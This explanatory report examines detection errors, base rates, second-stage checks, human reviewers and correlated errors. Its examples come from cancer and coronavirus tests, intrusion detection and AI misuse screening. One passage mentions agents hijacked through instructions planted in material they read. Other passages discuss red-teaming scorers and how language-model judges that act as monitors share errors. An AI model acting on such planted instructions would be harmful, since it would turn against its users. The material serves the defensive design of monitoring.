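# Second Checks and Human Review as Ways to Reduce the Cost of Detection Errors

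## Detection errors, their costs and the layers that can be added

Hospitals screen for cancer, banks screen card payments for fraud, and AI companies screen requests to their models for attempts at misuse. In each setting, a system picks out the suspicious cases from a large number, and somebody then acts on them. Every such system makes errors. A healthy woman may go through a biopsy because of a shadow on an X-ray, and another woman's tumour may keep growing because the same test missed it.

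An organisation can respond to these errors by building a better detector or by adding layers around the existing one. A layer can be a second test for the cases the detector flagged, a person who reviews them, or an arrangement that makes mistakes less harmful. Both responses take money and skilled labour, so spending on one usually leaves less for the other. Comparing them requires a few terms and some simple arithmetic.

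### The two errors

A *detector* is any system that sorts cases into flagged and not flagged. Examples include a blood test and a classifier, which is a program that learns from labelled examples how to score new ones. A *flag* is a signal that a case is probably what the detector is meant to find, though the actual likelihood is often lower than "probably" suggests. A *false positive* is an innocent or healthy case that the detector flags. A *false negative*, or *miss*, is a real case that it does not flag.

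The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are real. *Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real. People easily confuse the false-positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. A false-positive rate of 1% means that the detector flags one innocent case in a hundred, but the share of its flags that are wrong can be much higher.

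Take a detector that screens 1,000,000 cases, of which 1,000 are real. Its sensitivity is 95% and its false-positive rate is 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The detector finds 950 real cases and misses 50. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 innocent cases, or 9,990. Of the 10,940 flagged cases, only 950 are real, a precision of about 8.7%. Someone reviewing the flagged cases will see ten or eleven innocent ones for each real one.

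### Why most flags are wrong when real cases are rare

The detector in this example is a good one. False positives swamp the hits because innocent cases outnumber real ones 999 to 1, and 1% of a huge group is more than 95% of a tiny one. Precision follows from three numbers:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

If sensitivity stays at 95% and the false-positive rate at 1%, the base rate alone moves precision from nearly perfect to nearly useless.

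| Base rate | Hits per 1,000,000 cases | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

Researchers tend to test detectors in conditions like those in the upper rows of the table, but organisations often use them in conditions like those in the lower rows. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with tools such as e-mail, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in the material it reads. In the test sets that included both normal and anomalous cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total, and none of the eleven evaluations varied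 that share.

The same researchers then calculated how one of their own detectors would perform if attackers had hijacked only 2% of sessions. Given one hijacked and one ordinary session, it would rate the hijacked one as more suspicious about 88% of the time (a score of 0.879 on the usual summary measure). Its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Changing only the proportion of harmless sessions that looked like attacks moved the precision between 3.9% and 11.7%. The 2% is an assumption, because nobody knows the real share, but a lower share would lower the precision further.

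In medicine, too, a larger share of positive results are false when the condition is rare. In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned about false positives from coronavirus tests. RAPS (2020), the professional society for regulatory affairs, reported the FDA's example of a hypothetical test that correctly clears 98% of uninfected people. If one person in ten has the disease, 80% of positive results are correct, but this falls to 30% if one in a hundred has it. *AI-Assisted ECG diagnostics*, a German article of June 2026, does the same calculation for software that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in 50-year-olds. Of 1,000 patients, 208 would test positive, and four of those would have the condition.

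People with medical training also misjudge this. In *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014) revisited a 1978 finding that most of the physicians, house officers and students in a small study overestimated precision. Their quiz used the base rate of the running example, 1 in 1,000, and a false-positive rate of 5%. The correct answer for precision is 2%, but only 14 of 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students gave it, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The problem is easier when it is presented as counts of cases, like those in the tables above, than as percentages. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, a 2023 paper on how to teach test interpretation, traces that result to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995).

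Computer security provides an extreme example of the effect. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small network that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which touches ten records. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Cutting its sensitivity to 70% would lower that share only to 58%, so the share depends much more on the false-positive rate than on sensitivity. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the network's one security officer would face about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of all alarms would be genuine.

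Axelsson expected the officer to stop looking at alarms long before that point. He had no experiments on security staff and relied on studies of operators in power stations and factories, but an example from aviation offers some support. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) reports that the US aviation authority once ordered collision-warning devices on airliners shut down because they distracted pilots and controllers so badly. If false positives lead people to ignore flags, they also cause misses, and the damage is greater than the table of outcomes for the detector alone shows.

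Precision is also hard to measure when real cases are rare, because a small difference in the false-positive rate changes it a great deal and small tests cannot detect small differences. *SITO* (2026) describes a test of a commercial service that screens text for harm. In three of six categories, the service flagged none of the 115 to 118 harmless English texts, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a false-positive rate of 3.2%. At that rate, with 1% of texts harmful, only one flag in five would be correct. In the other three categories, the observed rates implied that 18% to 36% of flags would be correct. The testers had written the harmless texts to resemble harmful ones, so the service would probably do better on ordinary traffic.

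### Putting a price on errors

A miss and a false positive rarely do equal harm, so counting errors is a poor way to compare systems. *Expected cost* is the number of misses times the harm of one miss, plus the number of false positives times the harm of one false positive, plus the cost of any checking. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the matching rule for single cases, which is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost, given how probable each possibility is. The units need not be money, and Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness as alternatives.

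Suppose that in the running example a miss causes 2,000 units of harm and a false positive causes 50, each measured relative to the right decision on that case. The 50 misses cause 100,000 units and the 9,990 false positives cause 499,500, so the total expected harm is 599,500 units. No checks have been added yet, so this total includes no expense for them. With no detector, the organisation would miss all 1,000 real cases, causing 2,000,000 units of harm. The detector removes about 70% of that harm even though more than nine in ten of its flags are wrong. False positives account for five sixths of the remaining harm, although each one causes only a fortieth as much as a miss.

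These prices also determine when a flag is worth raising. If a case has probability *p* of being real, passing it costs 2,000 × *p* on average and flagging it costs 50 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 50 ÷ 2,050, or about 2.4%. Above that threshold flagging is cheaper, even though a case just over it is almost certainly innocent. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, while approving a fraudulent payment costs the full amount. He also counts a $20 benefit for stopping a fraud and a 2% gain on each honest payment approved. For a $1,000 payment, refusal is the better choice once the probability of fraud passes about 4%. The threshold is much higher for a small payment, so the running example simplifies by giving each type of error a single price.

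### Why moving the threshold only trades errors

Most detectors produce a score and flag anything above a *threshold* that somebody chooses. The threshold is the easiest thing to adjust. Swets and colleagues explain the limits of adjusting it with an eye test for glaucoma, where the score is the pressure inside the eye. In their illustration, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. A threshold of 30 misses the diseased eyes below it and flags the healthy ones above it. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but also flags more healthy eyes, and raising it does the reverse. Neither change reduces the overlap that causes the errors.

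They also give illustrative numbers for this trade-off in mammograms. Moving from a strict threshold to a lenient one raises the share of cancers found from 80% to 95% and the share of healthy women flagged from 20% to 50%. Because far more women are healthy than have cancer, the additional false alarms greatly outnumber the additional cancers found. Among 1,000 women, ten of whom have cancer, the lenient threshold finds one or two more cancers and flags 297 more healthy women, close to 200 for each additional cancer found.

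Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the relative costs of the two errors. In the running example one miss costs as much as 40 false positives, so a stricter threshold lowers the expected cost as long as it removes more than 40 false positives for each additional miss. The best threshold is the point where this stops being true. Finding it can save a good deal, but many organisations have not tried. Swets and colleagues complain that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high sensitivity and did not mention false positives. Once the threshold is at its best setting, any further gain must come from other changes.

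Improvement can come from a detector that separates the two groups better, but the result still depends on the base rate. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images, including an ensemble, which merges the outputs of several detectors into one score. If 1% of images are synthetic, the ensemble's precision is 13%, compared with 57% for one of the single detectors, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high.

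### Three kinds of layer

A *second-stage check* is a further test, by machine or person, of cases that a first detector has selected. It changes the number of errors. For example, the FDA told laboratories and health care providers to consider a confirmatory laboratory test after a positive rapid coronavirus test. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) similarly concludes that detection is best used to trigger closer review when no stronger record of a picture or video's origin survives.

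In the running example, a check on the flagged pile would cover 10,940 cases instead of a million, and about one in eleven would be real instead of one in a thousand. The check can clear false positives, but it can also wrongly clear some of the 950 hits, which adds misses. It cannot recover the 50 real cases that the detector did not flag. Those are among the 989,060 unflagged cases, roughly one in 20,000, so a check for them would have to use very few resources per case.

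A *human reviewer* also changes the number of errors, but costs more per case. Reviewers can use context that an automated detector lacks, but they too have a sensitivity and a false-positive rate, which may be harder to control. In the 1970s the US Air Force carried 149 metal specimens around 17 bases and asked technicians to find the cracks. Swets and colleagues report that false-positive rates among the 121 who used ultrasound ranged from zero to almost 100%. Knowing that a system includes human review is therefore not enough to predict how that review will affect its errors.

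A *preventive measure* reduces the harm of each error but not the number of errors. For example, an AI company might pass a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, so that an innocent user still gets an answer. If such a measure cut the harm of a false positive from 50 units to 25, the running example would still contain 9,990 false positives, but the expected cost would fall by 249,750 units. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (2008) proposes something close to this for computer networks. Acting on every alarm is too costly when hackers are rare, and ignoring alarms makes the system pointless, so the paper focuses on rules for responding to alarms.

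A better detector could save the same 249,750 units by halving its false-positive rate to 0.5% without losing any hits. Whether an organisation should pay for a better detector or an added layer depends on what each costs, and also on factors that error rates don't capture, such as whether a second check repeats the first one's mistakes and whether tired reviewers still read the cases. The general question is when adding a layer reduces the cost of errors more than spending the same effort on the detector.

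## How two checks combine, and what shared errors do to the result

A second check can cover either the cases a detector flagged or the ones it didn't. Checking the flagged cases removes false positives, but it can't recover misses and may add more by wrongly clearing true positives. Checking the unflagged cases recovers misses but adds false positives.

### Formulas for the two arrangements

Let *s₁* be the detector's sensitivity and *f₁* its false-positive rate, and let *s₂* and *f₂* be the same rates for the check. If the two make their mistakes independently of each other, the pair has these rates:

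| | Sensitivity of the pair | False-positive rate of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Check the flagged cases | s₁ × s₂ | f₁ × f₂ |
| Check the unflagged cases | s₁ + (1 − s₁) × s₂ | f₁ + (1 − f₁) × f₂ |

When the second check covers only the cases the detector flagged, a case stays flagged only if both flag it, so the true positive and false positive rates both fall. When it covers only the unflagged cases, a flag from either is enough, so both rates rise. Medical writers often call the first arrangement serial testing, or "believe the negative", and the second parallel testing, or "believe the positive".

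The words "serial" and "parallel" are a little misleading, because timing does not affect the error rates. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* (Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou, 2025) shows that giving everybody both tests at once produces the same errors as waiting for the first result before deciding whether to give the second, but uses more tests. In the running example, running the second test only on flagged cases takes 1,010,940 tests in total, compared with 2,000,000 for running both tests on every case. There are 16 ways to turn two yes-or-no results into one verdict. If both tests are better than chance, the only ones worth considering are the two in the table and using a single test.

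Public health programmes have long used a second test to confirm positives, most notably for HIV. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on tropical diseases, argues that developers should stop trying to build one perfect test. A very sensitive test can go first to catch nearly all infections, and a more specific one, possibly slower and more expensive, can then confirm the positives. The pair is less sensitive than the first test alone. In the article's example, the initial test finds 95% of infections and the confirmatory test 80%, so by the formula the pair finds only 76%.

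### Why the unflagged pile is so expensive to check

In the running example, the unflagged pile holds 989,060 cases, of which 50 are real. Suppose a human reviewer charges 5 units a case, recognises 95% of real cases and correctly clears 80% of innocent ones. Reviewing this pile would recover about 47 of the 50 misses, worth 95,000 units, but the reading alone would cost 4,945,300 units. The reviewer would also flag 197,802 innocent people.

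A cheap automated check could do better, but only with a very low false-positive rate. If it caught 80% of the misses and flagged 0.1% of the innocent cases, it would save 80,000 units on misses and add 49,450 in new false positives. The net saving would be 30,550 units, so the check would have to cost less than about 0.03 units a case to run. With a false-positive rate above roughly 0.16%, it would add more cost than it saved even if it were free to run.

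Böttcher and colleagues list ways that coronavirus antibody surveys have combined tests. Some surveys required two positives and others accepted a positive on either test, but none on the list gave a second test only to people whose first result was negative. That would be expected for a rare condition, since nearly everyone would test negative at first and need the second test.

### A reviewer compared with a better detector

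Suppose the same reviewer reads the 10,940 flagged cases, which costs 54,700 units. The reviewer clears 80% of the 9,990 false positives, leaving 1,998, and wrongly clears 5% of the 950 hits, or 47.5 on average. The alternative is to halve the detector's false-positive rate without losing any hits.

| | False positives | Misses | Cost of review | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector alone | 9,990 | 50 | 0 | 599,500 |
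| Original detector and reviewer | 1,998 | 97.5 | 54,700 | 349,600 |
| Better detector alone | 4,995 | 50 | 0 | 349,750 |
| Better detector and reviewer | 999 | 97.5 | 29,725 | 274,675 |

The reviewer and the better detector each save about 250,000 units. These savings already account for the reviewer's pay but not for the cost of improving the detector, so on these figures the reviewer is slightly better. That could change with volume, because reviewers have to read every new batch, while developers do most of their work once and can spread its cost over many batches.

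The near-tie also depends on the cost of a miss. The reviewer leaves fewer false positives than the better detector but almost twice as many misses. Their total costs are about equal when each miss costs 2,000 units, but the better detector's total is lower if a miss costs noticeably more.

Using both the better detector and the reviewer costs least, but together they save less than the sum of what each saves alone. A reviewer who saves 249,900 units on the original detector saves only about 75,000 on the better one, because there are fewer false positives to clear and the reviewer can still wrongly dismiss just as many hits. An organisation that has already made one improvement should therefore recalculate how much the other would save.

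Adding a reviewer also changes the best threshold for the detector. With review, flagging an innocent case costs 15 units on average instead of 50, because the reading costs 5 and there is a one-in-five chance of still incurring the 50. The probability above which a flag is worth raising therefore falls from 2.4% to about 0.8%. By lowering the threshold, an organisation can catch some cases it would otherwise miss, provided the reviewer does as well on the additional cases as on the old ones.

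### When a check pays for itself

A check on flagged cases lowers the expected cost if

false positives cleared × cost of a false positive > real cases wrongly cleared × cost of a miss + cost of reviewing

In the example, the left side is 7,992 × 50, or 399,600 units. The right side is 47.5 × 2,000 plus 54,700, or 149,700. The reviewer saves the difference, 249,900 units.

If everything else stays the same, the reviewer breaks even when a miss costs about 7,260 units, or 145 times as much as a false positive. Above that cost, the reviewer does more harm than good, despite removing 80% of the false positives. This is a serious limit for anyone screening for disasters, where a miss can be thousands of times worse than a false alarm. How rarely the reviewer clears a real case matters most in such screening. If the reviewer wrongly cleared 1% of hits instead of 5%, the break-even cost of a miss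 would rise to about 36,300 units.

The value of the review also depends on precision, the share of flags that are real. At the original prices, this reviewer is worth having only while that share is below a quarter, and the detector in the example reaches a quarter when about one case in 285 is real. A review that saves a lot of money at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would therefore lose money at 1 in 100, because the reviewer would wrongly dismiss too many real cases for each false positive removed. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes work from the 1980s by Hershey and colleagues, which found that in medicine, too, another test makes the whole sequence worse for some combinations of prevalence, accuracy and outcomes.

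A second check can also lose real cases because of how the surrounding software groups them. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to verify findings from a scanner that looks for security holes in websites. The scanner bundled 91 findings into about 30 alerts. When the model gave one verdict per alert, dismissing a false finding also dismissed any real ones in the same bundle. The best setting for this approach removed 42.9% of the scanner's false positives, and the scanner and model together reported 51.7% of the real vulnerabilities. Judging each finding separately removed 47.6% of the false positives and, with a better prompt, raised the share of real vulnerabilities reported to 62.1%. The test used only 200 cases on two practice websites, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but the bundling problem would arise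 wherever one verdict covers several cases.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) describe another source of misses in *Agentic Security*, a survey of tools for AI-run security testing. When an automated judge cannot evaluate a case, such as after an error or a blocked response, many programs record that the attack failed. The unscored cases are probably real more often than the rest, since a successful attack is more likely to produce output that a provider blocks. If one hit in ten in the running example came back unscored and the software filed it as cleared, that would add about 90 misses and 180,000 units, most of what the reviewer saves. Noumi and colleagues recommend recording "unscoreable" as a separate outcome.

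### When both stages make the same mistakes

The formulas so far assume that the detector and the reviewer err independently. That is, they assume that among innocent cases, the reviewer is no more likely to make a mistake when the detector has made one, and likewise among real cases. This is often untrue. The alarming words in a harmless message may fool both a classifier and a tired reviewer.

Let *a* be the share of innocent cases on which the detector errs and *b* the share on which the reviewer would err if shown all of them. The chance that both err on the same innocent case is

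ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. It is zero if they are independent and positive if they tend to fall on the same cases. Veterinary researchers use the same correction, written as a covariance, in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep.

In the running example, *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2. With no correlation, the chance that both checks give a false positive is 0.002, and 1,998 false positives remain after the review. With a correlation of 0.1, the chance is about 0.006, and about 5,974 remain, three times as many. The reviewer clears 40% of the false positives instead of 80%. If nothing else changes, the expected cost is about 548,400 units, and the review saves only 51,100 instead of 249,900. At a correlation of about 0.126, the review saves nothing.

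A correlation of 0.1 between the detector's errors and the reviewer's is larger than it looks. The detector errs on only 1% of innocent cases, so the two cannot both err on more than 1%, which caps the correlation at about 0.2. A value of 0.1 is therefore halfway between an independent reviewer and one who confirms every false positive. If an organisation knows both error rates but not how often the errors overlap, the number of surviving false positives could be anything from 0 to 9,990. At 9,990, the expected cost is 749,200 units, well above the cost with no reviewer.

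If the detector and the reviewer tend to recognise the same real cases, the reviewer will wrongly clear fewer of the detector's hits. In the example, a correlation of 0.1 among real cases would cut wrongful clearances from 47.5 to about 43 and save 9,500 units, which is small compared with the loss on false positives. The same overlap is a drawback when checking the unflagged pile, because the checker is most likely to miss the cases that the detector missed.

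*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests are dependent, the accuracy of the later one differs between people who tested positive on the earlier one and people who tested negative. Similarly, a reviewer who clears 80% of randomly chosen innocent cases may clear only 40% of the innocent cases that the detector flagged. The cost calculation should use the 40% figure, so an organisation should test the reviewer on a sample of flagged cases whose true status has been established by other means.

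Such measurements are often missing. Fanshawe and colleagues note that researchers commonly evaluate each test in a separate study, so the overlap can't be calculated. They suggest trying a range of plausible correlations and seeing how much the result changes. Böttcher and colleagues assume independence in their main formulas partly because test manufacturers rarely report information about dependence.

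### Reason's Swiss cheese model

Safety specialists make an informal argument for layers. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no damage, because another slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let the hazard through.

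The model appeals to designers of detection systems because if four independent layers each let one hazard in ten through, only one in 10,000 gets past all of them. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson objected in 2011 that the model simply assumes that the layers are independent and that whether their holes line up is partly random. Sidney Dekker, another critic, argued that thinking in separate parts leads safety staff to improve each component and neglect the system as a whole.

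Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, defend the model. They point out that the critics attack the simplified drawing of 2000 and ignore earlier versions. One from 1993 has a separate arrow showing that managers' decisions can weaken the barriers without any mistake by an operator. They also note that Leveson's critique misreads the model by treating the operator's unsafe act as the last event, when the last event is the accident. They suggest that some critics had commercial reasons to promote rival models, which may be true but doesn't affect whether barriers fail independently.

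Reason's own article gives a stronger reply to the independence objection. He wrote that decisions by designers and managers can create what he called latent conditions, such as understaffing, time pressure and alarms that nobody trusts, which can lie dormant for years. One such condition can open holes in several slices at once. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website, gives the example of a hurried hospital technologist who mislabels an X-ray film or hangs it backwards, and a hurried surgeon who fails to notice. It calls this a common failure mode and adds that in health care the holes line up distressingly often, more than they would if the checks were independent.

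So Reason did not claim that layers fail independently, though the drawing makes it easy to think so. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, summarised the model as holes that open and close at random and line up by chance. In his survey of health professionals who knew the model, most agreed that fixing a hole would make the system safer, but surprisingly few chose the option of adding a barrier.

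Reason said that no experiment could refute the model and that he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense. He cared more about whether it was useful. It probably is useful for persuading people to look beyond the last person who made a mistake. But it can't help estimate how many false positives a second check will remove, because that depends on how much the holes overlap, and the model has no measure of overlap.

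### How much real checks overlap

Fanshawe and colleagues describe a case where two tests shared many of their errors. Patients in Oxford with bowel symptoms took a stool test for traces of blood, and some later took the same test again. Among the 1,299 who did not have cancer, the first test was positive for 129. If the two results had been independent, about 11 people would have had a false positive both times, but 63 did. Using the repeat test to clear the first test's false positives would have removed only about half of them, even though the repeat test was negative for more than 90% of all the people without cancer.

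The repeat test did not recover missed cancers either. The first test found nine of ten cancers, so the pair should have found 99% if their errors were independent. The pair found only 90%, because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. Ten cancers are far too few for a firm estimate, but the figures for false positives are based on many more people. An obvious explanation for the repeated false positives is that some people bleed for reasons other than cancer, and the second test detects the same blood.

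Combining two checks can still work well when their errors overlap. *Evaluation of the comparative accuracy of the complement fixation test*, a study of tests for glanders, a disease of horses, compared four blood tests with false-positive rates between about 0.5% and 3.8%. Requiring both tests in a pair to be positive lowered the rate to 0.1% or less for all six pairs. The study notes that dependence between tests reduces the gain, but these tests were accurate enough individually that the combined rate was still low.

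For AI systems, most of the relevant evidence comes from language models that act as judges, marking answers or choosing the better of two. A common way to express their overlap is the effective number of independent judges:

effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where *k* is the number of judges and ρ their average error correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) the average correlation among nine judges was 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. Under independence that should have happened less than once. According to the formula, even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

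*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves, and so overrated models weaker than themselves. A second check that shares the first one's errors will likewise tend to pass the errors it was added to catch.

Using a second judge from a different developer is better than using a near-copy of the first, but the two judges' errors are still far from independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding a judge that differed only in its seed raised the effective number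 of independent judges by just 0.11.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about juries, which decide by majority vote. Juries made up entirely of Qwen3 judges had error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. Mixed juries whose members all worked from the same prompt also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. For one kind of jury, a formula that included the measured correlation predicted accuracy to within two percentage points, while a formula that assumed independence was typically off by eight or nine. Developers can therefore measure the overlap in errors and plan for it.

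These studies cover judges of text quality and correctness, so the exact correlations may not apply to misuse detection. But the findings matter for proposals to add a language model as a second check after another detector. Noumi and colleagues calculate what such a model could achieve in red-teaming, where developers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. Their testing program had reported many refusals as successful attacks because the refusals quoted the harmful phrase it was searching for.

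In one example, 5% of attacks succeed, and a simple scorer flags 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so its precision is 0.14. A judge then reviews the flagged attempts, confirming 85% of the real successes and wrongly confirming 10% of the failures. The *likelihood ratio* of a check is its sensitivity divided by its false-positive rate, which is 3 for the scorer and 8.5 for the judge. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 25.5, and precision rises to 0.57. Out of 1,000 attempts, the scorer flags 330, of which 45 are real successes. The judge removes about 256 of the 285 false positives and loses about seven of the real successes.

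All of these figures are calculated from assumed error rates. Noumi and colleagues say the gain depends on the judge's errors being independent of the scorer's. If the judge repeats the scorer's verdict wherever the scorer was wrong, its effective likelihood ratio falls to 1 and precision stays at 0.14. They describe asking one model twice with different prompts as "one detector with extra latency" and warn against it in particular.

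They advise choosing a judge from another provider, a judge that looks at another type of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the model cannot fake. Given the results for mixed panels and juries, changing the provider looks like the weakest of these options. Judges from different companies still read the same text and answer the same question. A check that uses other evidence, such as a user's account history or a probe of a model's internal activity, might be right where a text classifier is wrong, but this has to be measured on the cases that the classifier flagged.

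## Which cases to send to a human reviewer

The reviewer in the last section read all 10,940 flagged cases. An organisation can instead use the detector's scores to decide some cases automatically and send only the rest to a person.

The basic rule for choosing cases for human review comes from pattern recognition research. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a program should decline to classify an item. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the usual form of the rule, which is to decline whenever the expected cost of the program's best answer is higher than the cost of declining. If a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs 0.1, the program should answer only when its best answer is at least 90% likely to be right.

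Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the program declines to answer at each threshold. If the program declines items with more than a 10% risk of error, an item it only just answers has a 10% chance of being wrong. Adding up the chances of error for all the answers gives the expected number of errors without anyone checking the answers. This works only if the program's probabilities are correct.

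### Deriving the referral band from costs

In a layered system, a person reviews the cases that the program leaves undecided. The *referral band* is the range of scores for these cases. Its edges depend on the average costs of three options for a case with probability *p* of being real. As before, letting the case pass costs 2,000 × *p* and acting on the flag costs 50 × (1 − *p*). Reviewing it costs 5 units plus the harm from the reviewer's mistakes.

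If a reviewer makes no mistakes, a review costs 5. That is less than the cost of letting the case pass if *p* is above 0.0025, and less than the cost of acting if *p* is below 0.90. The reviewer should therefore see every case with *p* between those two values.

The reviewer in the example wrongly clears 5% of real cases and wrongly confirms 20% of innocent ones. The cost of a review is then

5 + 0.05 × 2,000 × p + 0.20 × 50 × (1 − p) = 15 + 90p

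This is cheaper than letting the case pass if *p* is above about 0.008, and cheaper than acting if *p* is below 0.25.

| Probability that the case is real | Let it pass | Act on the flag | Perfect reviewer | Example's reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 50 | 5 | 15 |
| 1% | 20 | 49.5 | 5 | 16 |
| 2.4% | 48 | 49 | 5 | 17 |
| 10% | 200 | 45 | 5 | 24 |
| 25% | 500 | 37.5 | 5 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 25 | 5 | 60 |
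| 95% | 1,900 | 2.5 | 5 | 100.5 |

The upper edge moves furthest because the reviewer sometimes clears real cases. In a batch of 100 cases, each with a 50% chance of being real, the reviewer clears 40 of the 50 innocent ones, which saves 2,000 units, but also clears 2.5 real ones on average, which costs 5,000. Reviewing all 100 costs another 500, so acting on all of them without review would be cheaper. If the reviewer wrongly cleared only 1% of real cases, the upper edge would rise from 0.25 to about 0.58.

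The lower edge rises because the reviewer also wrongly confirms a fifth of the innocent cases.

If acting automatically on a case that is 30% likely to be real seems wrong, because seven in ten such people are innocent, the objection is to the 50 units assigned to a false positive. That figure might suit a declined card payment, but it is far too low for a police report. At 500 units, the same reviewer should see cases that are between about 5% and 79% likely to be real.

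### Fixed review budgets

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) use two thresholds to decide which cases people review. The program automatically rejects cases below the lower threshold and accepts those above the upper one, and people review everything in between. For each limit on the number of reviews, Muric and Minton search for the pair of thresholds that gives the best result.

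If both kinds of error count equally, the value of a review is the probability that the automatic decision would have been wrong. This is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, so the budget should go to the cases with *p* closest to 0.5. If the costs are unequal, the most valuable cases to review can be far from 0.5. With the running example's costs, a review is worth most when *p* is 2.4%.

Muric and Minton's stated objective is flawed because it counts only the real cases found, so accepting every case would maximise it without any review. They mention the total number of correct decisions as an alternative. Many of their results use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and sensitivity and therefore penalises false positives.

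They simulated 10,000 cases at a time, with most scores close to 0 or 1, and tried 900 pairs of thresholds 100 times each. With a fifth of the cases going to reviewers and an even balance of high and low scores, the best F1 was about 0.93. Precision rose quickly with the first few reviews and then levelled off, while sensitivity rose more slowly. In all three score distributions they tried, further reviews eventually helped very little, because the program would almost always have decided the remaining cases correctly.

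The simulated reviewers never made a mistake, so extra reviews could waste time but could not add errors. With the example's reviewer, however, extending the band above 25% makes the result worse. Real cases were also common in these simulations, making up about 35% of even the set with the fewest, judging by its score distribution. For the same amount of review, F1 was lower in that set than in one with about 65% real cases. Muric and Minton attribute this to less confident predictions, but the two score distributions are mirror images, so the predictions are equally confident in both sets. A likelier explanation is that F1 gives no credit for correctly clearing innocent cases, so it falls when real cases are scarcer.

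They also tried the method on their own system for matching duplicate records. It reached an estimated F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs going to reviewers. However, they had no record of which pairs really matched, so they calculated the estimate from the system's own probabilities. If those probabilities are overconfident, the true F1 is lower.

### Learning to defer

A referral band sends a case to a person because its score is in the middle, whether or not the person is likely to do better than the classifier. A classifier might be 60% confident about both a sarcastic post and a post in a dialect that none of the reviewers speak. Chow's rule treats the two posts alike, although a reviewer can help only with the sarcastic one.

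*Learning to defer* is a way of training a system to take the reviewer's strengths into account. Madras and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and in 2020 Mozannar and Sontag gave it a training method with firmer mathematical foundations. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, explain how it works. The system consists of a classifier and a second component that chooses between the classifier's answer and the expert's. The best choice is to defer whenever

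probability that the expert is right about this case ≥ probability that the classifier's best answer is right

Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "defer" to the classifier's possible answers. Training always rewards the true answer, and also rewards "defer" whenever the expert got the case right. The system therefore learns to defer on the kinds of case that the expert handles well and the classifier does not. The basic version counts all errors equally, so in the running example it would need weights that make a miss count 40 times as much as a false positive.

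It also needs many training cases with both a true answer and the expert's answer, which is a serious obstacle when real cases are rare. In the running example, a reviewer would need 500 hours to check a random sample of 10,000 cases at three minutes each, and the sample would contain about ten real ones. That is far too few to learn which real cases the reviewer tends to miss, so the organisation would have to collect more from elsewhere.

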